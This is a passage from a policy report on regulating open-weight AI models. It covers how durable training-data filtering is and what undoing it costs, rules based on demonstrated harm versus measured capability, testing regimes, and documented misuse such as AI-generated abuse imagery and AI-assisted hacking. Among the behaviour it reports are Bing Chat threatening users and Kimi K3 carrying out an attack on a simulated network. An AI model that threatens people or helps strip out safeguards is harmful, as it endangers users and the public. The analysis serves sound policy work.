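| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering and suppression, medicine | 1 billion | Restored with 2.09 million tokens |

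Filtering looks about 3,000 times more durable in the first study than in the one in the third row, but the two used different models, subjects, filters and measures of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text. A model may regain a field's style and vocabulary well before its facts.

Evaluators can't tell from these numbers alone whether a safeguard is good enough. As with marginal risk, they have to compare the cost of undoing it with the cost of getting the same help elsewhere. If no equally capable model without the safeguard is free to download, the alternative might be to hire an expert or train a model from scratch, and a safeguard that costs nearly as much to undo would be valuable. Undoing a safeguard for 50 dollars is far cheaper than either alternative. Only the first person has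 to pay, because that person can publish the restored model.

An attacker may spend more on training data than on computing time. Creating WMDP, the set of tests and documents used in *Deep Ignorance*, cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. In the protein study, however, the data were free because most viral sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the data or the models.

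It is also uncertain whether these results carry over to the models that worry governments. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers test filtering on subjects such as medicine or Spanish because small models can't do anything very dangerous. In several experiments filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the evidence is mixed on how model size affects the fine-tuning needed to undo it. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning data to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount needed after filtering alone fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens to 0.10 million, as the models grew ninefold. Larger models may also learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open problems, along with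 filtering in many languages and in images.

The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless ranks filtering among the two most important techniques for open-weight models, alongside audits with full access to the weights. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported some filtering of harmful content without publishing the details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well such safeguards work in the real world.

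### Why biology suits these methods better than coding

Filtering training data works best when a danger depends on precise facts found in writing that is easy to identify. Much of the knowledge behind biological weapons is like this. A developer can identify the relevant papers and remove them, and most people using a chatbot or coding assistant won't miss them, though biologists will, because vaccine research draws on the same virology.

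Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering a whole field of science out of the training data gives more durable results than filtering out a niche topic within it. Filtering does little about tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

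Hacking is a much harder case. A model that can find flaws in a program to fix them can also find flaws to exploit, and it learns to do both from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their subjects, but they trained that module on academic papers. Deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers, but they did not test whether the model could still break into a computer. Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network took programming, planning and persistence over dozens of steps. Customers want these same abilities from a coding model, so removing them would leave a developer with little to publish.

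## When a harm counts as demonstrated

Developers can't yet remove a coding model's hacking ability without ruining the model, so some of the protection has to come from law. The signatories of the July letter want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That could mean actual injuries, observed attempts at misuse, or dangerous capabilities measured in tests. A law that applies only after an injury can't prevent the first catastrophe, but it might if it applied once tests found a dangerous capability.

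### Injuries, attempts and capabilities

Ordinary English favours the narrowest reading, because a test result shows a risk and people don't usually call a risk a harm. The signatories seem to follow this usage. In the copy of the letter that Microsoft hosts, they concede that open weights carry risks, but they tie protections to harms and warn against restricting open models prematurely. Yet in the same sentence as demonstrated harms, they mention benchmarking and red teaming, which mostly produce evidence about capabilities. It would be odd to praise these tests if their results could never count, so the wording alone doesn't settle which reading is right.

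Injuries are the hardest evidence to dispute, although someone still has to show that the model contributed to them. A rule based on injuries works fairly well for harms such as fraud, which are frequent but limited in each case. A few hundred victims are enough to establish a pattern, and the rule can then protect everyone else. But the first injury from an engineered pandemic might be part of a disaster that kills millions. If the model is open-weight, the government can then act only against its users, its hosts and later models.

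A rule triggered by attempts can take effect earlier, since many attackers fail or get caught before they do serious damage. A developer might notice a customer repeatedly asking about a particular toxin, or police might find a modified model on a suspect's computer. Attempts are also evidence that someone wants to do harm, which laboratory tests can't provide. But the rule can be triggered only by attempts that somebody notices.

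Measured capability is the only one of these kinds of evidence that a government can have before anyone outside the developer has used the model. Moonshot was already offering Kimi K3 through its own service when the British and American testers published their results, but the weights did not come out until four days later. During those four days, a government with authority over Moonshot could have acted on the results under a rule based on capabilities, but it would probably have had no evidence to act on under a rule based on injuries, because the model was a week old.

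The drawback of a capability rule is that it will hold back some models that would never have caused harm, because attackers may lack the materials, patience or motive to use the capability.

### Misuse that nobody sees

Evidence of attempted misuse is much easier to collect for closed models, because every request to the developer's servers can leave a record, while misuse of a downloaded model usually leaves none that the developer or the authorities can see. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models cheap enough to run locally have made it impossible to detect misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to check what people use the models for.

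That goes a bit too far for the largest models, since the companies that host them could keep records and report abuse. Investigators can also find traces of a model on a seized computer or a victim's network. But a careful attacker can avoid the hosts by using a smaller model or private hardware, and an investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong.

Differences in detection rates can badly distort the record. Suppose criminals misuse a closed model and an open-weight model 1,000 times each. The closed model's developer detects 30% of the cases on its service, while investigators trace only 1% of the cases involving the open-weight model. The record then shows 300 cases for the closed model and 10 for the open-weight model, making the open-weight model look 30 times safer despite equal misuse.

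The signatories concede that modified versions are difficult to trace, which weakens their standard. The harder a model is to trace, the less of the harm it causes anyone will be able to demonstrate. A government that relies on observed misuse would need to correct for the cases it missed, but it has no good way to estimate how many there were.

### NTIA's plan to collect, evaluate and act

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is the most developed official answer to what evidence should count. After a consultation that drew 332 comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government continuously collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the results warranted it.

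To collect evidence, the government would do its own research, encourage audits and, where appropriate, compel them. It would also set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became public. NTIA wanted audits of the leading closed models too, because their capabilities help predict what open models will later be able to do. For each risk, officials would keep a list of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

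To evaluate the evidence, officials would track what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. NTIA notes that restrictions work best before the open-weight release, because it may be impossible to withdraw the capability afterwards.

The government would consider acting once the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It could require a licence before release, or let developers offer a model through a hosted service but not publish the weights. It could also leave the model unrestricted and instead restrict something else an attacker would need, such as laboratory materials.

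An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. One indicator is how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to no special education. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from heavily regulated suppliers down to a local shop. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the suggested response is to do nothing.

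NTIA offers the grid only as an illustration, with no real thresholds, but the grid does not require anyone to have built a weapon. Officials would first red team the best open and closed models, then ask experts how much the models helped. NTIA clearly meant measured capability to count as evidence, which goes further than the most natural reading of the July letter.

NTIA also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them. It warned that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that justified a restriction might emerge only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. That evidence would come too late for an open-weight model, though there would still be time to act on a closed one.

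President Trump revoked the executive order that called for NTIA's (2024) report in January 2025, less than six months after the agency announced its recommendations. The following month, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the revocation might permanently stall a Commerce Department proposal to make developers report on their models and computing power.

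NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models, and the institute's successor, CAISI, has tested several Chinese open-weight releases. CAISI has also estimated how far they trail closed models, which is a way of measuring the runway. But as far as is publicly known, the government has never adopted the thresholds or the list of responses. American officials therefore have some of the evidence NTIA wanted, but no published rule for what to do with it. The White House's decision in August 2026 to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme suggests that such a rule is not close.

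### The case for waiting

Governments have often overreacted to new technologies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give several examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making online. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the export rules, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

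Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they think it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already occurred. A restriction on releases also burdens companies and their customers, even though other people cause the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan would first try a less burdensome measure where one would work, such as helping hospitals fix their software.

A mistaken restriction does harm even if nobody notices it. NTIA expected limits on publishing weights to slow safety research and thought they might push investment and talent to countries with looser rules. A ban would also stop outsiders from gathering some of the evidence needed to decide whether the ban was justified.

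Established companies could also use safety rules to keep out competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. This is a strong objection to a rule aimed only at open weights, but a weaker one to a testing requirement that covers both open and closed models and exempts the less capable ones. Even under that requirement, a large company could absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one.

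The historical examples are less reassuring than they look. A government can repeal a bad export rule, as happened with encryption, but no one can take back a released model. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that defenders benefited because the tools were freely available. But those programs only found flaws, whereas K3 planned and carried out an entire attack on a simulated network. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers briefly had an advantage in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

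They also accept more precaution than the title of their essay suggests. They put voluntary testing before deployment low on their scale of extraordinary measures and say it could give defenders more time if done well. They mainly object to trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation indefinitely, which they think would require increasingly intrusive controls.

### Evidence as a condition and evidence as a goal

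Researchers had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The AI policy publication Transformer noticed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" during the debate. Many came from sceptics of catastrophic risk, who implied that policymakers should leave such risks alone until there was evidence for them.

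In the best-known statement on this question, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, 17 academics wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They worried that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

But they called for an early-warning system instead of waiting for injuries. It would combine laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities with reports of misuse after release. They also suggested that researchers agree in advance on a blueprint matching conditions to policy responses, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Their examples of conditions are "specific model capabilities" and "specific demonstrated harms". They list these separately, which suggests that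 they don't count a capability itself as a demonstrated harm, but that either could justify action.

Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for instance, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth launch, after nine successful flights had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

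They compare calls for more evidence with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. They also point out that five of the 17 academics, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the original article did not disclose these ties. The publishers later added a general notice about unlisted affiliations. Readers should have known about the ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is only partly fair, since tobacco companies opposed rules despite extensive evidence of actual deaths, while much of the evidence about AI catastrophes concerns capabilities.

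In the more useful part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as a ban on publishing certain weights. Process rules govern how a developer does it, for example by requiring a risk assessment. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted one of them, a government AI institute.

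Given this distinction, the two groups' positions are fairly close. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard to highly committal policies, and a duty to test and report is much less committal than a ban. A mandatory testing regime contains both kinds of rule, since requiring the test is a process rule and blocking a model that fails is a substantive one. A government could adopt the process rule while still debating the substantive one.

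However, open weights complicate the plan because several of the 15 measures, such as regular usage reports and shutdown procedures, depend on what the developer can see or control after release. Process rules for open-weight models therefore have to rely mostly on evidence gathered before release.

### A worked decision

How much evidence a government should require depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. The right amount differs for open and closed models, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of leading to serious misuse. The misuse would do 10 units of harm before anyone could respond, and another 500 if nobody could recall the model. Keeping the weights private would mean losing 3 units of benefit.

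Expected harm is 1% × (10 + 500), or 5.1 units, from an open release and 1% × 10, or 0.1 units, from a closed one. Publishing the weights adds 5 units of expected harm but only 3 of benefit, so the same evidence about the model could justify a closed release without justifying an open one.

The 10 units of early harm occur either way, so they don't affect the choice. Keeping the model closed is better whenever the chance of misuse, multiplied by the harm that recall would prevent, exceeds the lost benefit. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

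| Assumption | Cost of open release | Cost of keeping it closed | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5.1 | 3.1 | Closed |
| Chance of misuse is 5% | 25.5 | 3.5 | Closed |
| Chance of misuse is 0.5% | 2.55 | 3.05 | Open |
| Harm without recall is 200, not 500 | 2.1 | 3.1 | Open |
| Lost benefit is 8, not 3 | 5.1 | 8.1 | Open |
| Other open models would cause 60% of the extra harm anyway | 5.1 | 6.1 | Open |

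Waiting for more evidence before restricting the model is the better policy in the last four rows. In the final row, which accounts for marginal risk, this release would add only 40% of the extra harm.

The break-even chance of misuse is 0.6%. No one can measure the probability of a rare catastrophe precisely enough to tell 0.5% from 1%, so the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. The developer will usually be able to publish if the government must show that the chance is above 0.6%, but the weights will usually stay private if the developer must show that it is below that.

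Testing first can beat both options. Suppose the 1% reflects uncertainty about the model, which has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the probability of serious misuse is 10%. A perfect test delays the release, for a loss of half a unit. The developer then publishes the model if it is harmless and otherwise keeps it closed, which loses 3 units of benefit and leaves 1 unit of expected harm. The average loss is 0.5 + 10% × 4, or 0.9 units, far below the 3.1 or 5.1 units from the other two options.

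This advantage disappears if the test misses half of all dangerous models, because the average loss then rises to 3.25 units, slightly more than the loss from keeping every such model closed. Real tests are better at finding dangerous abilities than at ruling them out, so a government shouldn't assume that testing is always better than keeping models closed.

### The lag as warning time

Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by several months, and defenders could use that time. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Once a closed model shows a dangerous capability, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can start preparing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more broadly that adaptation is a crucial complement to limits on the capabilities themselves.

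Toner argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Something that needs a huge computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep a fixed capability away from terrorists permanently would have to watch more and more people and machines, with less and less success. Toner thinks this would be ineffective and dangerous to freedom.

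She would use the buffer to strengthen defences. Against cyberattacks, that might mean helping operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery. Against biological attacks, it might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She stresses that she isn't an expert in either field and that this is only a sketch.

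Delaying open releases or recognising a dangerous capability sooner can lengthen the buffer. Toner supports limited delays but opposes indefinite restriction. In the worked example, suppose a short delay causes a loss of half a unit and lets defenders reduce the harm that occurs without recall from 500 units to 200. Publishing the model after the delay would then result in a loss of 2.6 units, less than publishing it immediately or keeping it closed.

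Many defences take longer to put in place than the buffer lasts. If hospitals need 18 months to fix their systems and open models catch up in six, the hospitals are exposed for a year. A six-month delay to open releases would halve that exposure, but only if foreign developers also waited. Governments may also waste the time. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also favour stronger defences, admit that American efforts so far have been underwhelming, because this work needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

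Toner herself says the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. She also limits the strategy to misuse by people and is less optimistic that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

Defenders also get less time than the measured lag between closed and open models, because they can start preparing only once somebody recognises the capability. If a closed model has the capability six months before an open-weight model does, and testers take two months to recognise it, defenders have four months to prepare. If an open-weight model reaches the capability first, they have no lead time.

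## Harms on record and the legal protections that answer them

Some harms from open-weight models have already happened and don't need to be inferred from tests. Offenders use these models to make sexual images of children and of adults who never consented, and the United States, Britain and the European Union have passed laws against such images or the tools that make them. It is much harder to establish what open weights have contributed to fraud and hacking. In biology, nobody has publicly linked an injury to any AI model.

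### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to examine child abuse images, probably keeps the best public record of AI-generated abuse imagery. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

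These counts don't show how much of the increase is due to open-weight models. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says only that new open video models "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos. The totals also depend on where IWF's analysts look and what the public reports. AI-generated material is still a small part of the problem, appearing in 491 of the roughly 311,600 reports that IWF confirmed in 2025, or under 0.2%, although one report can cover many images.

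The offenders' own behaviour is better evidence that open-weight models contribute to this harm. IWF calls open-source systems, its term for open-weight models, their "tool of choice". On one dark web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models, some of them trained to reproduce the faces of identified victims. People normally need a model's weights to make a modified version that others can download, so these custom models are hard to explain without open weights. IWF has also seen forums ban members for using hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might be able to trace them. This evidence is strong, though nobody can say what share of the images come from open-weight models.

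### Intimate images of adults and classmates

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that open image models considerably increased the risk of altered intimate images. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) later measured part of the supply in the University of Oxford study *Deepfakes on Demand*, finding nearly 35,000 downloadable custom models for imitating particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. Many of the models were evidently meant for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

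Most people who make such images probably use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and never handle a model file. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports that these apps had reached 483 million downloads and over $122 million in revenue by April 2026. Their makers seldom disclose which model an app uses, so it is usually unknown whether the model was open or closed.

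Closed services have caused the same harm. In January 2026, users got Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to sexualise photographs of women and children. After an outcry, X said it would stop Grok from editing images of people in revealing clothes (The Independent, *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos*, 2026).

Police can often find the offender without knowing which model made the image, because the offender and the victim know each other. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls came forward and 11 boys were identified as having made or circulated the images. In South Korea in 2024, fake images spread through more than 200 schools, universities and the military, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

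### Laws for users and platforms

The new imagery laws bind different people and took effect at different times:

| Law | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal offence | People who publish images or threaten to | In force since May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms that carry users' content | Enforced since 19 May 2026 |
| UK offence of creating fake intimate images of adults | People who create or request them | In force since 6 February 2026 |
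| UK offence on intimate-image generators | Makers and suppliers | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators | Makers, suppliers and possessors | Passed in April 2026, but not in force in the official text of 25 August |
| EU ban on AI systems for such imagery | Mainly companies that supply or use the systems | Applies from 2 December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers both real photographs and AI fakes, so prosecutors don't have to show which model the offender used. A person who makes a fake intimate image of an adult and keeps it private commits no offence under the Act. In Britain, it is an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to create it, under a provision that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought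 into force.

The American law also requires platforms to give victims a way to request removal. A platform must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request or face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC has sent warning letters, as Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026) reports, but it doesn't seem to have brought a case against a platform yet. Britain's new law also sets a 48-hour deadline, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026).

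Removal limits the harm but rarely undoes it. An offender with a model on a laptop can make a new image that differs from the old one, and the victim then has to start the removal process again. Copies also circulate in encrypted groups that no platform inspects. The IWF cites a 2017 Canadian survey in which nearly 70% of survivors of child abuse imagery constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images.

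These laws apply to what someone does with a model, so they put little burden on people who use open-weight models lawfully. They burden platforms and their users more. A platform risks a large penalty for leaving an unlawful image up but very little for removing a lawful one, so it will probably remove some lawful images.

The threat of being caught seems to influence offenders. The forums that forbid hosted services do so because their members fear being traced, but those members seem to have switched to local models instead of stopping. An arrest at another school may be more likely to deter a teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate, because he can be identified whatever software he uses.

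### Laws against the tools

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also targets the tools, making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. Once the offence is in force, police who find such a model on a seized computer won't need to find any images it produced. The official text of 25 August 2026 still marked the offence as prospective, although some press reports that year described it as already in force.

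The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. This is a sensible distinction for open-weight models because a company can publish a general image model without committing the offence, while someone who fine-tunes that model on abuse images can still go to prison.

The offence for tools that make fake intimate images doesn't cover possession, and its maximum sentence is three years. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that somebody made or supplied the tool for creating such images. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without the subject's consent. How this defence would apply to an open-weight developer is uncertain. The developer can't monitor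 users, but it could have removed sexual images from the training data, and a court might treat that as a reasonable step. The Home Office published guidance for police on this offence in October 2026.

Someone who checks whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. The Act also lets the government make regulations that permit chosen organisations to carry out such tests. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the responsible minister extended the plan to intimate images and extreme pornography. IWF welcomed the change but pointed out that companies still have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results. Even so, Britain has probably come closest to what the July letter describes, since it combines protections against a well-documented harm with a legal way to test for it.

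The EU ban is part of a package of amendments to its AI Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it covers AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Act's older prohibitions apply to companies that supply a forbidden system or use it professionally, even if the system is open-source, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the Act distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, and a weights file usually becomes part of a system only when somebody adds an interface. If the new ban works the same way, it will apply more clearly to the company behind a nudify app than to the developer of the general model the app uses.

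The AI Act mostly leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so member states need criminal law for private offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reported in 2026 that AI-generated child abuse imagery was not illegal in every member state and that a directive to change this was still under negotiation. The IWF also found no US federal law that explicitly criminalised the image generators.

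### Sites that host models

Thousands of custom models spread through a few popular websites, so these sites are an obvious place to intervene. Britain's new offences give them a reason to act without making them inspect every upload. A site commits no offence by storing a user's illegal generator if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it once it finds out. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. The American removal duty is less useful here because it covers images but not the models that can produce them.

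Sites also set their own rules. Civitai, a popular site for custom image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban went further than most laws because it also excluded harmless portraits. Payment companies can be very effective against a business that depends on them, but lawful users have little chance to appeal.

Taking a model off a website makes it harder for newcomers to find, which helps when many offenders are impulsive and unskilled. It helps much less against people on dark web forums, who keep their own collections and trade them privately.

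### Fraud and cybercrime

Most well-documented criminal cases involve closed models, partly because their developers can see what customers do. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts.

At least one clear case involves an open-weight model. Google's threat researchers reported in November 2025 that Russian state hackers had used malware against Ukraine that got its instructions from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached the model through a service run by Hugging Face, so a company could in principle have cut off access even though the model is open-weight. There is good evidence that the model was involved, but only weak evidence that it made much difference, because experienced hackers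 could easily have written the instructions themselves.

A test can also be mistaken for a crime. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built, and it had demonstrated a capability without harming anyone.

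In fraud cases, the model used is usually unknown. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of his colleagues. The public record doesn't show whether the criminals used open models, closed ones or a mixture. Victims can rarely tell, and police have little reason to ask if the answer won't help them find the money.

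Fraud and hacking are already crimes whatever tools people use, so governments can prosecute them without a new offence covering open-weight models. The greater difficulty is finding and arresting offenders in other countries, and a new AI law would do little about that.

Financial harm is easier to repair than the harm done by images. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer fraud, up to £85,000. This rule protects people without anyone having to identify the model, and it encourages banks to stop suspicious payments. Reimbursement suits ordinary fraud better than attacks on essential services, because a refund can't undo the injuries patients may suffer when an attack shuts down a hospital.

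### Biology

In biology, the evidence on record comes from tests, such as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with closed models, so a rule that required an actual injury would have no case to apply to.

Criminal law already covers biological weapons, and in the United States the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. That may deter some people, but it is unlikely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or a government that doesn't expect to be prosecuted. The authorities also can't count on finding the attacker quickly. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the man it held responsible, and he had died before it could charge him.

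Punishing misuse puts almost no burden on legitimate biologists, which is an advantage over restricting their tools. But a law that works mainly by punishing the attacker afterwards is not enough on its own against an attack that could kill thousands.

### Liability and licences

Civil liability might give developers a reason to prevent harm, since they would have to pay for it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

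The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model for nothing should be exempt. A company is not exempt if it charges for its software or, for most uses of the data, takes users' personal data in exchange. Many open-weight developers fall in between, because they give the weights away but earn money from hosting or, as with Kimi K3, from licences for large businesses. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers them. They will also have to decide whether a model counts as open source when its training code is secret and its licence restricts its use, which is doubtful.

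A company that builds a commercial product on an exempt model can be liable for defects in that model, while the volunteer who made it is not. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. This rule is fair to the original developer but little help to a victim when an anonymous person has removed a model's safeguards and published the result.

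The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. A purely financial loss doesn't count, so most victims of fraud would get nothing from it. A person in a fake intimate image would have to show a recognised psychological injury and persuade a court that the model was defective even though it did what its user wanted. The directive seems much better suited to accidents, such as a medical product that gives dangerous advice.

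Victims can instead sue the person who shared an image. The Legal 500 describes several routes under American federal and state law, including the Violence Against Women Act. These suits depend on finding that person and on that person having money.

Licence terms are weaker still. The original licence of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, forbids using it to exploit or harm children. A respectable company will take this term seriously because its lawyers read licences and it has assets to lose, but the term won't deter someone who is prepared to commit a serious crime. Usually only the developer can enforce the licence, and it has to discover the breach first. However, a clear prohibition gives the developer grounds to ask a website to remove an abusive version of the model.

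### The harms this approach suits

Rules tied to demonstrated harms work best when the harm is frequent, the person responsible can be found, and each case is limited in scale. Fake intimate images often meet the first two conditions. The damage to each victim can be severe and lasting, but one case does not threaten thousands of people, and the law can protect others afterward. Ordinary fraud is frequent and each case is limited in scale, but the offender is often beyond the reach of the law. Biological attacks meet none of these conditions.

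The law was slow even in the clearest case, where hardly anyone disputed that the harm was real or defended the people causing it. IWF published its first report on AI-generated child abuse imagery in October 2023. Parliament passed the offence against the image generators two and a half years later, in April 2026, and it still wasn't in force in late August. During that period, the number of AI-generated abuse videos IWF found in a year rose from 13 to 3,443. Governments would probably take longer to act on a harm whose evidence was contested.

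Supporters of this approach can fairly reply that laws against misuse apply to models people downloaded years ago and to foreign models that no domestic regulator had a chance to test. A possession offence can even apply to a file that has never left its owner's computer. Testing before release can affect only unpublished models, and a ban on future releases would leave existing copies in place. No other legal tool covers them, so governments will need laws against misuse whatever they decide about future releases. But police have to find the copy or its user first, and for the worst harms they would have to do so before the attack.

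## Voluntary and mandatory testing regimes

Criminal law mostly takes effect after someone has misused a model, so a government that wants to prevent the worst attacks has to find out what a model can do before the weights are public. It can rely on developers who choose to test, or it can set up a testing regime, meaning standing rules about which models go to which testers before release. By late 2026 the United States, several American states, the EU and China all had rules that partly established such a regime, but none required the developer of a powerful open-weight model to pass an independent test of dangerous capabilities before publishing it.

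### What a regime has to settle

Any testing regime must specify which models it covers, who tests them, what access the testers get, which results count as too dangerous, and what happens after such a result.

Whether a testing rule covers a model usually depends on the computing power used to train it, which developers can roughly estimate before they start. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, used 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 30% of the level at which the EU's strictest rules normally start and 3% of the level in California's law. Yet CAISI judged a later version of K2 the most capable Chinese model at the time. Compute thresholds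 are easy to apply but miss efficient models, including those that learn from a stronger model's outputs. Capability thresholds catch these models, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it meets the threshold.

The tester can be the developer, an auditor the developer hires, or a government institute. Developers know their models best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Hired auditors are more independent, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the big AI companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations. Government institutes avoid that problem if the law guarantees them access, though they need money and skilled staff. For an open-weight model, access has to include the weights and permission to fine-tune them, since users will have both.

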